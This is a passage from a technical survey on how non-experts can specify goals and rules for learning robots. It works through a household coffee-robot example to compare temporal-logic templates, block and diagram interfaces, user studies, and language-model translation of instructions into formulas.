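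The obvious translation of "before" therefore differs from the experts' translation, and the participants were much better prepared than the person in the bedroom. If no entry in the menu fits, *Property Specification Pattern Notes* advises users to adapt one slightly, but this requires the knowledge of logic the menu was supposed to replace.

### Sentences with fixed slots

Structured natural language lets users write specifications in a limited set of sentence forms. In 2008, Hadas Kress-Gazit, Georgios Fainekos and George Pappas published a small English grammar for robots, with sentences such as "if you are sensing the person then stay there". Their compiler sorts the sentences into assumptions about the robot's surroundings and requirements on the robot, then produces a logical formula stating that the assumptions imply the requirements. Software then computes a controller that satisfies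 the formula, or reports that none exists, so the robot doesn't have to learn by trial and error.

The part of LTL behind this grammar has three kinds of clause: what is true at the start, what is always true from one step to the next, and what must happen again and again. An instruction to visit the kitchen therefore becomes G F kitchen, and the robot keeps going back forever. Because there is no "until" operator, the stricter rule "if the person is asleep, stay out of the bedroom" is easier to write than "stay out until the person first wakes", which needs an extra proposition that records whether the person has woken.

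NASA's requirements tool FRET divides each sentence into fields. Here is "the robot shall, until awake, satisfy not in the bedroom":

| Field | Content | Part in the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Blank, so the whole run | None here; a mode such as "cleaning" would limit the rule to that mode |
| Condition | Blank | None here; otherwise, the event that triggers the requirement |
| Component | The robot | None; it records which part of the system is responsible |
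| Shall | Always this word | None |
| Timing | Until awake | W w |
| Response | Satisfy not in the bedroom | NOT b |

The result is (NOT b) W w, since FRET requires the response to continue if the person never wakes. The timing field largely determines what the requirement means, and its wording can mislead. With "before awake" instead of "until awake", the robot only has to be out of the bedroom at some step before the person wakes, which it does by starting on its charger. If the user leaves the field blank, FRET assumes "eventually", and one step outside the bedroom is again enough. Forgetting "always" was the most common writing mistake in the LTL studies, and users could make the same mistake in FRET by leaving the timing field blank.

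FRET shows an explanation and a diagram of each requirement, which may help users catch such errors. But its designers intended it for engineers, and published accounts of its use come mostly from engineers and researchers describing their own projects. Those accounts can show that the fields are enough to specify, say, an aircraft engine controller, but they don't measure how often newcomers pick "before" when they need "until".

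### SPECTRL

Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani (2020) designed SPECTRL, a language specifically for learning agents, in *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks*. The basic specification is "achieve" followed by a condition the agent must reach. "Ensuring" adds a condition that must hold at every step of the task, a semicolon puts one task after another, and "or" offers a choice between tasks. *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (2025) describes the language as a fragment of LTL built from reach-avoid tasks, in which the agent must reach a goal while avoiding certain states.

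The strict bedroom rule takes one line:

achieve (coffee delivered) ensuring (out of the bedroom or person awake)

The "before" rule is more awkward. An obvious attempt, "achieve (person awake) ensuring (out of the bedroom); achieve (coffee delivered)", makes the person's waking one of the robot's tasks. A run then fails if the person stays asleep. It also fails if the robot's only delivery, to the hall table, comes before the person wakes, because the delivery belongs to the second task. Since the compiler gives partial credit for completed tasks, a robot that could wake the person would earn credit for doing so.

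The compiler translates a specification into a task monitor, a finite-state machine with registers that store numbers. For the specification "reach the kitchen, then the hall table, while avoiding the bedroom", the monitor's states record which places the robot has reached. Two registers store scores for how close it came to the kitchen and the table, calculated as 1 minus the distance, and a third stores its smallest distance from the bedroom so far. The reward for a finished run is the lowest of the three values, so values of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3 give a reward of 0.3. The robot may pass the kitchen more than once, and its policy also chooses which pass to count.

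Jothimurugan and colleagues give unfinished runs partial credit for completed subtasks and for progress on the current one. They guarantee that this doesn't change the best policy when actions have no random effects. In their tests, the agents reached a success rate of at least 97% on every task.

That figure describes the learning algorithm, not how well people write specifications. Someone also has to program each basic condition, along with a function that scores how close it is to being true. That function is easy to write for a condition about distance to a wall, but it isn't clear what "nearly awake" would mean.

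A language like this can stay in use even when the algorithm that trains agents from it is replaced. *Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications* (2021) replaced the original training method with one that plans a route through the subtasks and learns each separately. The amount of training this method needs grows roughly in proportion to the specification's length. *Decoupled Behavioral Cloning for Scalable Inductive Generalization in RL from Specifications* (2026) still uses "achieve" and "ensuring", for example to have a robot arm reach the top block of a tower and then a drop box.

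### Inkling's goal statements

Zhao and Campos (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Agent Training with Goals for Real World Tasks*, went further towards everyday words by adding goal statements to Inkling, a Microsoft language for training control systems. A goal lists objectives, each with a name, a measured value, a range and one of five verbs: reach, drive, avoid, minimize or maximize. In Microsoft's *Moab Tutorial 1*, a robot learns to balance a ball on a plate from two objectives, "avoid" to keep the ball from falling off and "drive" to bring it to the centre. *Moab Tutorial 3* adds an obstacle, which takes one more "avoid" line.

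"Avoid" applies throughout the run, so an "avoid" line for the bedroom would stop the robot from ever bringing coffee there. "Until" and "then" were only planned, and the planned "until" is strong, so it would again require the person to wake. An engineer could work around this by defining a value that is 1 when the robot is in the bedroom and the person is asleep, and telling the robot to avoid it, which gives G (b IMPLIES w).

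A verb's explanation can also differ from its formula. Zhao and Campos explain "drive" as getting to the target range quickly and staying there as much as possible. Their formula has the form G F, which on a finite trace only requires the value to be in range at the last step. The incentive to stay in range comes from the rewards, which the compiler calculates from the distance to the target at each step.

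The compiler makes other decisions that the user doesn't see. As the technology company Cape Software explains in a sample project, violating an "avoid" objective ends the training episode. Zhao and Campos attach a penalty of 2 for every step that remains, so later violations receive smaller penalties, which the word "avoid" doesn't suggest. In a 200-step episode, the penalty for entering the forbidden area is 300 at step 50 and 20 at step 190.

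Inkling reports how often the agent met each named objective, which is more useful to a household than a total reward because it shows which rule the robot is breaking. Zhao and Campos say that their experiments demonstrate great ease of use, but they didn't test any users. The experiments consist of successful training on problems such as filling a tank and running a chemical reactor.

### Specifications in layers

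Dividing a specification into layers can also make it easier to read. *Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning for Multi-Robots under Hierarchical Temporal Logic Specifications* (Luo and Liu, 2024) does this for LTLf. Suppose the robot has to bring the coffee first, and then the newspaper and the post in either order. The top layer is F (coffee AND F newspaper AND F post), where each name stands for a formula in the layer below, such as F (kitchen AND F bedside) for the coffee. For a task of this shape, the single flat formula needs an automaton with 17 states and 102 transitions, while the layered version needs several small automata with 8 states and 18 transitions in total.

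Layering doesn't reduce what the language can express. Luo and Liu prove that layered specifications can even express some tasks for several robots that no single LTLf formula can. But readers need to know that "coffee" in the top layer becomes true only at the step where the robot completes that errand. If they replace each name with its definition, they get a formula that accepts the three errands in any order. The order applies only to completion, so a robot that can carry several things may pick up the newspaper before it delivers the coffee.

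Unlike most designers of specification languages, Luo and Liu tested theirs on people. They recruited 25 participants online, all at undergraduate level or above and with a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. After an introduction to temporal logic, participants read formulas for a robot arm sorting blocks and chose the matching English instruction from four options. Each participant answered four questions with flat formulas and four with layered ones. Luo and Liu then excluded people with low scores, which left 20.

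| | Flat LTLf | Layered LTLf |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 65.0% | 86.3% |
| Average time per question | 78.3 seconds | 47.1 seconds |
| Share of preferences | 27.1% | 72.9% |

Participants gave 69 correct answers out of 80 with the layered version and 52 out of 80 with the flat formulas, and the layered version did better on all four tasks. In a separate set of questions, participants also preferred the layered version for six of seven tasks. The seventh had simple ordering constraints, for which a flat formula was adequate.

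This is the most direct evidence that a higher-level language helps readers, but it has weaknesses. The paired formulas were not equivalent, so the flat versions may have been harder for reasons other than their lack of layers. Excluding low scorers removed a fifth of the participants, probably those who most resembled end users. Participants also only had to recognise what a formula meant, not write one or notice that a rule allowed something they would object to.

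## Blocks, forms and diagrams for setting goals and rules

A user can drag blocks together, choose from drop-down lists or place boxes on a timeline instead of typing a restricted sentence. This prevents ill-formed input, because blocks that don't belong together won't connect and users can't misspell words they pick from a list. It also shows users the available vocabulary. Someone who sees "the person is awake" in a list knows that the robot has some way of detecting this, though not how reliable it is.

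As with a menu of templates, users can still make the wrong choice. If a user who wants to keep the robot out of the bedroom puts "robot in the bedroom" into an "always" block instead of a "never" block, the blocks still fit together, but the resulting rule requires the robot to stay in the bedroom.

### Four ways to program a home robot

Ayalew, Wang and colleagues built two interfaces that let non-technical people set up a reinforcement learning problem for a robot, and knew of no earlier ones. In 2025, *Enabling End Users to Program Robots Using Reinforcement Learning* compared them with two established ways of programming. The 409 online participants were fairly close to end users: 34% had some programming experience, 21% knew something about if-then rules for devices, and 8% had some experience with reinforcement learning.

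The simulated robot had an arm and operated in a home with a kitchen, a bedroom, a playroom and a porch. The ten tasks included carrying coffee to a person who might be in any room. Each participant learned one of four block-based methods from a tutorial and then attempted three randomly chosen tasks. Participants could watch simulations of what their programs did.

- In step-by-step programs, users listed actions in order, with loops and conditions where needed.
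- With if-then rules, they chose events and the actions these should trigger.
- With goals only, they described the outcome they wanted, and software worked out the actions.
- In the fullest version, they also listed the facts the robot should keep track of and the actions it could try.

A program counted as correct only if it produced the right result in every test run. The runs used different starting situations when the task required them.

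| Method | Correct programs | Average number of blocks | Confidence (out of 5) | Usability score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step program | 72% | 6.2 | 4.12 | 68 |
| If-then rules | 68% | 10.2 | 4.31 | 69 |
| Goals only | 60% | 2.8 | 4.05 | 62 |
| Goals, states and actions | 51% | 8.7 | 3.63 | 54 |

The fullest version did significantly worse than the other three. The goals-only version did significantly worse than step-by-step programs, but its 8-point gap to if-then rules was not significant. Ayalew and colleagues call the goals-only version a viable alternative to the established methods, which seems fair for an interface that nobody had used before. Its programs were by far the shortest but took no less time to write. All four methods averaged between four and five and a half minutes.

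Participants who stated only goals got two in five of their programs wrong, yet they were nearly as confident as those who wrote step-by-step programs.

### From priorities to rewards

Ayalew and colleagues worried that choosing numerical rewards would overwhelm people, since even experts struggle with it. Users instead gave each goal a low, medium or high priority, and the software assigned a reward of 1, 3 or 5 to every state in which that goal held.

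One task was to stay in the kitchen while avoiding a person who kept moving around. If a user gives "no person in this room" high priority and "in the kitchen" low priority, then when the person walks into the kitchen, the robot earns a reward of 1 per step by staying and 5 by leaving, so it leaves. If the user gives both goals medium priority, the robot earns 3 either way while the person is there, so it has no immediate reason to leave. Of the participants who submitted wrong goal-only programs, 30% had failed to set a clear order of priority in this task.

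The priorities are still discounted rewards, so a high-priority goal doesn't always come first. With the discount factor of 0.92 that Ayalew and colleagues used to time their software, a one-off high-priority reward of 5 that is seven steps further away than a medium-priority reward of 3 is worth about 2.8, so the medium-priority goal counts for more. Nor can any of the three levels rule anything out. If the sleeper made an undisturbed morning a high-priority goal, the robot would still weigh it against the coffee.

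Stating goals helped most when a task had many possible starting situations. In one task, the robot had to bring a toy to the playroom from an unknown room. The single goal "the toy is in the playroom" covers every case, whereas if-then rules have to specify the search and the return trip. Participants did significantly better with goals than with if-then rules here. In their discussion, Ayalew and colleagues also claim that goals have an advantage over step-by-step programs on such tasks, but they found no significant advantage in their tests.

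The most common mistake, made by 34% of the participants with wrong goal-only programs, was to list the steps of the task as goals. For the coffee errand, these might be "in the kitchen", "holding the coffee" and "coffee delivered". The robot can then earn rewards by standing in the kitchen, as it could under the badly designed numerical reward for the same errand. People who are used to giving instructions naturally describe steps, and the goal block lets them enter those steps as goals.

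Another 20% stated a goal that didn't work because the simulated robot could sense only the room it was in and had no memory of earlier steps. After carrying the last toy out of the kitchen, it couldn't tell from the next room that the kitchen was clear. In the fullest version, 49% of the participants with wrong programs had left out states or actions that the robot needed.

The experiment provides limited evidence about formal specifications, partly because the robot did not learn by trial and error. The software had a complete model of the transitions in a small simulated home and computed the policy by value iteration, which repeatedly updates each state's value from the values of the states that can follow. This typically took less than a tenth of a second, so users could try something, watch the result and correct it. They would get far fewer attempts if the robot needed a night of training.

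Second, the interface had no temporal logic. Users could describe a desirable situation but couldn't use "until" or "before" in goals, and the robot had no memory, so it couldn't have followed such a rule anyway. The experiment therefore didn't cover the sleeper's "don't come in before I'm awake."

### Smart-home rules from drop-down lists

*AutoTap* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2019) describes an interface that does produce LTL. The interface is for smart-home devices, not learning agents, but its formulas are safety rules of the kind a shield could enforce.

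The researchers first asked 71 owners of smart devices, 24% of whom had a degree or job in technology, for ten statements that their homes should satisfy. Nearly all the answers fit seven templates. This doesn't show that seven templates are enough for a household robot, because the researchers asked for statements that should hold "at all times", so people were unlikely to give ones that use "until".

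The user picks a template, chooses "always", "never" or "only", and fills the slots from lists of devices, states and events. With the coffee robot on those lists, the sleeper could make these choices, among others:

| Choice in the form | Formula | What the robot may do |
|---|---|---|
| "Robot in bedroom" should never be active while "person asleep" | NOT F (b AND NOT w) | Be in the bedroom only while the person is awake |
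| "Robot enters bedroom" should only happen when "person awake" | G (X enters IMPLIES w) | Enter while the person is awake, and stay if they doze off |
| "Robot in bedroom" and "person awake" should always occur together | G ((b AND w) OR (NOT b AND NOT w)) | Be in the bedroom whenever the person is awake, and at no other time |

The first formula is equivalent to G (b IMPLIES w), which a worst-case shield can enforce only by keeping the robot out altogether. The second may suit a shield better because it restricts only the robot's entry. Probably nobody wants the third, but it sounds harmless, and people did choose its equivalent.

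AutoTap turns such a formula into ordinary if-then rules. It builds an automaton of all the ways the devices could violate the formula, finds the transitions that lead into a violation and generates if-then rules to undo them. For "the window should always be closed while it is raining", or G (raining IMPLIES closed), it produces two rules: if it starts to rain while the window is open, close the window; and if the window opens while it is raining, close the window. People writing rules by hand easily forget the second.

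The second rule does let the window open for a moment before closing it. Zhang and colleagues accept this because they aim to make violations either impossible or brief. A few drops of rain do no harm, but the same approach would let the coffee robot drive into the bedroom, detect a sleeping person and drive out again. Having picked "never", that person could reasonably object.

In a second study, which required no experience with smart devices, 78 online participants used either AutoTap's form or a standard if-then editor. Each attempted seven of fourteen tasks. Participants using the form gave a higher share of correct answers on every task, and the difference was significant on five.

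In one of these tasks, a robot vacuum cleaner got stuck on the curtain string whenever the curtains were open. A single property can prevent this, but users writing if-then rules need two, one for the vacuum cleaner starting while the curtains are open and one for the curtains opening while it is running. Under 5% of the participants wrote both rules, while over 55% of those using the form solved the task. A common mistake with the form was to say that "curtain open" and "vacuum cleaner on" should always occur together, which makes the vacuum cleaner start whenever someone opens the curtains.

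However, users didn't find the form easier. It got an average usability score of 63, against 70 for the if-then editor, a difference just short of statistical significance. Zhang and colleagues also based the tasks on wishes from their first study, which probably favoured the form. Some tasks were still too hard. Every participant missed something in one that needed either two properties or six rules.

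People who described what they wanted did better than people who wrote if-then rules in this study, but not in the 2025 robot study. The tasks may explain the difference. When a requirement must hold all the time, people writing if-then rules have to foresee many exceptions, while a property covers them all. An errand, by contrast, has a beginning and an end, and many people find it natural to list the steps in between.

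### Drawing requirements with time limits

*VISPEC* (Hoxha, Mavridis and Fainekos, 2015) presents a tool for drawing requirements such as "within 30 seconds". The tool produces formulas in metric temporal logic, which, like STL, adds time intervals to the temporal operators.

To keep the coffee robot away from the bedroom door for half an hour, a user would choose "Always", enter the times 0 and 30, and specify a distance above one metre. The tool then offers several curves that meet this requirement, and the user picks one. The curve is only an illustration. The formula is G[0,30] (distance > 1) whichever curve the user picks, so choosing one where the robot slowly backs away does not require the robot to do so.

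For longer requirements, the user combines boxes on a timeline, and their arrangement matters. Suppose one box says that the person wakes within 40 minutes and another that coffee arrives within 30. Placing the second box below the first gives

F[0,40] awake IMPLIES F[0,30] coffee

where both times count from the start. If the person wakes at minute 35, the coffee should have arrived at least five minutes earlier. To have the 30 minutes start when the person wakes, the user must set the first box to "Always" and nest the second box inside it, which gives

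G[0,40] (awake IMPLIES F[0,30] coffee)

VISPEC distinguishes the two by indenting the second box and connecting it to the first. Its drawings have no "until", so the sleeper can't draw the original bedroom rule.

Hoxha and colleagues tested the tool with 20 students, mostly engineers with little or no experience with requirements, and ten engineers from industry who had such experience. After a 90-second tutorial, participants had up to 45 minutes to turn ten English sentences about cars into drawings. Experts in formal methods graded the resulting formulas from 1 to 5. The students' formulas averaged 4.43 and the engineers' averaged 4.76.

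These are good results for such a short tutorial, but a grade isn't a percentage of correct answers. A 4 meant that the formula was inaccurate but an automatic tool could help repair it. A 3, which Hoxha and colleagues set as the threshold for success, meant that a specialist would have to correct the formula. The study also had no group that wrote formulas by hand. Hoxha and colleagues assumed that untrained people couldn't do so accurately, which is plausible but leaves the size of the tool's benefit unknown.

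Participants had the most trouble with a sentence that required the car to exceed a speed of 80 at some point and the engine to then run fast for 30 seconds. A very similar task began with "if" and required the engine to run fast only after the car had exceeded that speed. A car that never reaches 80 fails the first requirement but meets the second. In the drawing, the difference is whether two boxes are grouped or only connected. Time spent on a task was unrelated to the grade, which Hoxha and colleagues took as a possible sign that people didn't notice their mistakes.

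Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos (2016), in *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, asked whether the drawings were to blame. They gave similar sentences to people with a working knowledge of temporal logic, who had to write the formulas themselves. One sentence said that at some time in the first 30 seconds the speed v would go over 100 and stay there for 20 seconds. One participant answered

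F[0,30] (v > 100 IMPLIES G[0,20] (v > 100))

No car can violate this formula. If its speed is 100 or less at any moment in the first 30 seconds, the implication is true at that moment. If its speed is above 100 for all 30 seconds, the implication is true at the start. The correct translation of the sentence is F[0,30] G[0,20] (v > 100).

Software can catch this kind of mistake without information about what the user wanted. Dokhanchi and colleagues added checks for formulas that are always true or can never be true, for redundant clauses, and for parts that make no difference to the whole formula. Such checks would be useful behind any graphical interface. But a bedroom rule with a gap for a second sleep would pass them, because it is neither always true nor impossible to satisfy.

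### Missions and state diagrams

Other editors let the user draw a whole task. *Events and Constraints* (2001) describes the TimeLine Editor, in which the user places events and required responses on a timeline, and the software converts them into an automaton for checking programs. *Extended LTLvis Motion Planning Interface* (Wei, Kim and Fainekos, 2016) presents an Android app for robots in which the user works with predefined areas on a map and can sketch preferred paths between them. The app produces an LTL specification from this input.

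García, Pelliccione and colleagues (2019), in *High-Level Mission Specification for Multiple Robots*, object that users of LTLvis still have to understand the LTL operators. Their editor, PROMISE, offers named tasks such as "visit", "patrol", "avoid" and "wait". The user arranges these in a tree, with branches for running tasks in sequence, trying an alternative when something fails, or reacting to an event.

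For the errand "kitchen, then hall table", the user could choose "ordered visit", which PROMISE translates as

F (k AND F h) AND ((NOT h) U k)

This formula is stricter than the three-state automaton for the same errand. On the trace {h}, {k}, {}, {h}, the automaton accepts the second visit to the table, but the formula is false because the robot was at the table before it had been to the kitchen. PROMISE also has a less strict "sequenced" visit, and the user has to know what each name means.

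PROMISE writes one formula for each task, while separate software follows the tree and decides which task is active. This can make it hard to see which tasks a rule covers. In García and colleagues' example, a low battery interrupts the robot's normal task and starts a trip to the charging dock, whose formula is F dock. If the sleeper attached "avoid the bedroom" only to the coffee task, the formula for the trip to the dock would not keep the robot out of the bedroom.

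García and colleagues ran two small studies, with nine and six participants. All were PhD students except one postdoctoral researcher, and they knew software engineering but not robotics. The first group specified a mission in both LTL and PROMISE, but the team used this study only for feedback on the design. The second group had a 45-minute seminar and a practice session, and everyone then completed four simple missions and a complex one, in at most half an hour each. Five of the six found the language user-friendly, but only two said the same of the software. García and colleagues acknowledge that people with other backgrounds still need to try PROMISE.

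In *Effects of specifying robotic missions in behavior trees and state machines*, Dragule, Bainomugisha and colleagues (2025) had end users work with the two most popular kinds of mission diagram, state machines and behaviour trees. A behaviour tree breaks a mission into smaller tasks and shows the order in which to try them. Participants rated both kinds above the midpoint for comprehension, and rated state machines slightly higher for usability. Dragule and colleagues nevertheless conclude that end users need basic training in these diagrams, programming and robotics. In a broader study of such tools, Dragule (2026) finds that they are built around robotics and programming concepts instead of their intended users' own concepts.

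Filippone, Pettinari and Pelliccione (2026) note that existing user studies of the two diagrams don't compare the wider range of ways to specify missions or cover complex real-world missions. The results also don't carry over directly to reward machines, even though a reward machine is a kind of state machine. The current state of a reward machine records what has happened so far, and the robot still has to learn what to do, whereas the current state in a mission diagram determines what the robot does. Someone who can read mission diagrams could easily mistake a reward machine for a list of instructions.

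*Improving User Specifications for Robot Behavior through Active Preference Learning* (Wilde, Blidaru and colleagues, 2020) describes a framework in which people mark constraints on a robot's movement in a graphical interface. Software then refines the specification by asking users about their preferences, so their first drawing doesn't have to be exactly right.

### Setting up and watching the training

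Some recent tools also help with the training itself. *MyoInteract* (Bhattarai, Selder and colleagues, 2026) presents one for designers who want to test a touchscreen or a virtual-reality menu on a simulated person. A reinforcement learning agent controls the muscles of a virtual body and learns to reach for targets and press buttons. Such an experiment used to require writing code, designing a reward function and training the agent for 12 to 48 hours.

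In MyoInteract, the designer combines pointing and button-pressing steps into a sequence, adjusts a proposed reward function and checks a picture of the targets before training starts. Sliders allow only valid values. During training, which takes less than an hour, the designer can see the success rate for each target and the separate parts of the reward. If the agent reaches three targets but never the fourth, the fourth may be out of reach, which a single overall score would not reveal. The designer can then watch videos to check whether the finished movements look natural.

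Bhattarai and colleagues held a workshop with 12 interaction designers who were new to this kind of simulation, and report that the designers could set up, train and assess an agent in one session. The participants design interfaces professionally and know what a good test looks like, so the result is weak evidence about people at home. But the separate success rates would also help the household, because if the robot always fetches the coffee but never gets it to the bedside, the owner knows which half of the specification to check.

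*AnyUser* (2026) lets users sketch what they want a domestic robot to do, such as which area to wipe, and add a few words. The 22 people in one of its studies included eight who were non-verbal and seven with little technical literacy, groups that most interface studies leave out. An expert observer rated how closely the robot's path matched each sketch. A sketch is a good way to show a robot where to go or which room to avoid, but the sleeper would need another way to add "while I'm asleep".

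## Translating ordinary language into logic and checking the result

The person in the bedroom could skip the menus and blocks and tell the robot, "Bring me coffee, but don't come in before I'm awake." Software then has to translate the sentence into a formula, and large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have become fairly good at this. But someone who can't read the formula needs another way to check whether it matches what they meant.

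### From a sentence to a formula

The translation usually takes three steps:

1. Find the phrases that describe situations and match each one with a proposition. Here, "bring me coffee" becomes d, "come in" becomes b and "I'm awake" becomes w.
2. Choose the temporal structure. With placeholders, the sentence reads "P1, but don't P2 before P3", and one suitable structure is F P1 AND ((NOT P2) W P3).
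3. Put the propositions back, which gives F d AND ((NOT b) W w).

Researchers call the use of placeholders "lifting". It makes training examples from one area useful in another, because "don't P2 before P3" has the same structure whether the sentence is about bedrooms or traffic lights.

Lifting can also introduce errors. English, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Grammar-Forced Translation of Natural Language to Temporal Logic using LLMs*, give an example in which a language model rewrote a sentence with placeholders and dropped the word "eventually", which the next step needed. They use a smaller model that labels each word with a number instead of rewriting the sentence: 0 if the word belongs to no proposition, 1 if it belongs to the first, and so on. This model handled at least 97% of sentences correctly on three datasets. On sentences with 11 to 15 propositions, it stayed above 95%, while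 GPT-4 fell to about 70%.

The translator also needs to be given the meaning of each proposition. *NeuroNL2LTL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) supplies a description of each proposition along with the sentence. Without the descriptions, the share of correct formulas fell from 28% to 19%. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026), language models made up their own propositions, and poor ones were a common weakness. For example, some models defined "connection successful" and "connection unsuccessful" as two separate propositions, which allows both to be true at once. The coffee robot avoids this problem because its labelling function fixes the list of propositions.

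### From pattern classifiers to language models

Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, sort earlier translators into three generations. The first generation parsed restricted English or sorted sentences into known patterns and filled in the slots. For the second, researchers trained neural networks on pairs of sentences and formulas, which are scarce because experts have to write the formulas. The third generation relies on large language models, and three of its best-known systems appeared in 2023:

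- nl2spec produces a formula together with a list of "sub-translations", which pair each phrase with a piece of the formula. A user can correct one pair instead of rewriting the whole formula.
- Lang2LTL finds the phrases that refer to places or objects, matches them with a known vocabulary and translates the lifted sentence.
- NL2TL uses a large language model for lifting and a smaller, specially trained model for the formula.

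Much of the work since then restricts or checks what the model produces. A language model writes one token (a word, a symbol or part of one) at a time and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. In grammar-constrained decoding, software sets the probability to zero for every token that would make the formula ill-formed. After F, for instance, the next token can be d or NOT but not AND. English and colleagues also apply the restriction during training, and their model chooses among at most 20 tokens at each step instead of about 32,000. The output is then always well-formed, but it may not have the intended meaning, since (NOT b) U w and (NOT b) W w are both well-formed and mean different things.

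Quansah and Bonnah add a logic checker called Spot. Their model first writes stilted English such as "always, if b, then w", which fixed rules convert into G (b IMPLIES w). Spot then tests whether at least one trace satisfies the formula and at least one violates it. If the formula fails this test, or if the stilted English doesn't parse, a repair module tries small edits, such as adding a missing parenthesis.

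The checks also served as rewards in training. The translator received a reward for formulas that parsed and passed the checks, minus a deduction for each repair. Although these rewards don't depend on whether a formula is correct, the share of correct formulas fell from 28% to 18% without this training stage.

Schön and colleagues' translator answers fixed questions about the user's sentence instead of generating text. For example, it identifies whether there is a place the robot must never go and, if so, which one. Software then fills the answers into templates. The user can speak freely, but the translator can only choose among the specifications that the templates allow.

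A second version handles nested rules that no menu covers. It builds the formula from the top down, choosing a symbol for each open position. For the coffee formula, it would have to choose AND first, then F and W, then d, NOT and w, and finally b. Both versions are small enough to run on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, so the household's requests needn't leave the flat. On that computer, the menu version takes about a second per sentence.

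### How accurate the translations are

Measured accuracy depends on what counts as a correct translation. Exact match requires the same symbols as a reference formula, so NOT F (b AND NOT w) is marked wrong if the reference is G (b IMPLIES w). Logical equivalence accepts it because exactly the same traces satisfy both formulas. Schön and colleagues and Quansah and Bonnah use Spot to test for equivalence. *SCP-NL2TL* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses a checker that recognises certain rewritings, such as reordered parts. Newcomb and Ochoa judged every formula by hand.

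Language models can also judge translations, but this is risky. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (Aruta, Improta and colleagues, 2026) compared several model judges with human experts. The strongest commercial models were the least reliable, because they rejected too many faithful translations.

Schön and colleagues, who report the newest results for LTL, tested translators on three sets of sentences and counted a formula as correct if it was logically equivalent to the reference.

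| Translator | Robot instructions with numbered places | Sentences needing unfamiliar formula shapes | Commands for a mine rover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.0% | 74.0% | 97.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.5% | 73.3% | 96.2% |
| Question-answering translator | 80.0% | 66.3% | 95.4% |
| Best small language model with special training | 80.1% | 52.2% | 83.6% |
| Best small language model without it | 57.5% | 38.0% | 33.7% |

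Large cloud models perform best, but a small translator trained for the task comes close and runs at home. The rover result is the least surprising, because the researchers built all the commands from eleven families of rules and had a language model paraphrase them. Schön and colleagues note that instructions written by people are still scarce.

The middle column is the most relevant to unusual household wishes because its formulas have structures that the specially trained models had not seen, though its sentences concern only five colours. Even Claude Opus 5.5 mistranslated about a quarter of the sentences.

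English and colleagues saw a similar drop with their grammar-constrained translator. After training on 2,000 examples, it scored over 99% on three datasets of robot commands, compared with 87% to 98% for NL2TL and 68% to 79% for nl2spec run with GPT-4o-mini. But these datasets phrase a few formulas in many ways, and one has 2,130 sentences for 39 formulas. When they trained the translator on two of the datasets and tested it on the third, accuracy was 63%, 41% or 21%, depending on which one they left out. They report a single accuracy figure for each test, without separating exact match from equivalence.

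Newcomb and Ochoa used sentences from real software requirements, but only 15 of them. They gave each sentence to each of six models five times. The best model, GPT 5.2, produced a correct formula 83% of the time, and GPT 5-mini did so 63% of the time. Newer models have since replaced both.

The worst results came from a short permission, which allowed manual override except under two conditions. Only 17% of the formulas for it were correct, so length was not the main difficulty. A household equivalent is "you may come in, except when I'm asleep". With w for "the person is awake" and p for "entry is permitted", the typical mistake is G (w IMPLIES p). This permits entry while the person is awake but doesn't forbid it while they are asleep.

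Quansah and Bonnah's test set was much harder, with requirements from 13 fields and some very deeply nested formulas. Their system gave an equivalent formula for 27.8% of sentences, compared with 15.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best general-purpose model they tested. That model dates from 2024, so its score is weak evidence about current models.

86% of the system's formulas passed every check, but about two thirds of those that passed were wrong. In a sample of 100 of these wrong formulas, 41 had an operator in the wrong place and 28 had the wrong one of two similar operators, such as strong and weak until.

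### One sentence, several defensible formulas

All these figures measure agreement with a reference formula that someone else chose. Which formula to choose for the coffee request is far from obvious. The table shows four candidate formulas and three possible mornings.

| What the formula requires | Formula | The person never wakes; the robot leaves the cup on the hall table | The person wakes and dozes off; the robot brings the coffee in | The person never wakes; the robot brings no coffee |
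|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee, and no entry until the person first wakes | F d AND ((NOT b) W w) | Allowed | Allowed | Not allowed |
| The same, but the person has to wake | F d AND ((NOT b) U w) | Not allowed | Allowed | Not allowed |
| Coffee, and no entry whenever the person is asleep | F d AND G (b IMPLIES w) | Allowed | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| No entry until the person first wakes, and coffee only if they do | (F w IMPLIES F d) AND ((NOT b) W w) | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

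Few people would want the second rule, but some people would mean each of the others by the sentence. If the reference is the first formula, a translator that always returns it scores 100%, even though it gives the wrong rule to everyone who wants to be left alone during a second sleep. A translator that returns the third formula scores zero, even when the user wanted that rule.

Researchers differ on whether to translate such instructions with strong or weak until. *Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2023) translates "Don't pick up pie before putting fish in fridge" with strong until, so a robot that never touches either breaks the rule. Its appendix translates "don't go to bedside table before going to bookshelf" with weak until. Schön and colleagues use strong until in their template for staying out of a place until something happens, and point out that the classic pattern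 catalogue uses weak until. A translator limited to Schön's template can't produce the weak version, even when that is what the speaker means.

English and colleagues cite the instruction to go to the red room "and push the box into the green room", which becomes F (red AND F green). This translation treats "and" as "and then", which is sensible here but would be wrong for "bring the newspaper and the post".

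In the benchmark that Wang and colleagues use for LTL and STL, 114 sentences each appear with conflicting reference formulas. A translator that always gives the same answer to the same sentence can't match them all. GPT-5.2 with twenty examples got 48% of its translations wrong, while a much smaller model trained on data from the benchmark got about 2% wrong. The small model probably did better because it had far more opportunity to learn which formulas the benchmark's makers prefer, not because it understands English better.

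Aruta and colleagues take a better approach for one kind of ambiguity. They use a logic that describes what a group of agents can achieve no matter what the other agents do. A sentence about what "every agent" can achieve may refer to each agent alone or to all of them together. When both readings are legitimate, their dataset lists two correct formulas. A test can then accept either formula, but the software still has to involve the user to find out which one that user means.

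### Checks for someone who can't read the formula

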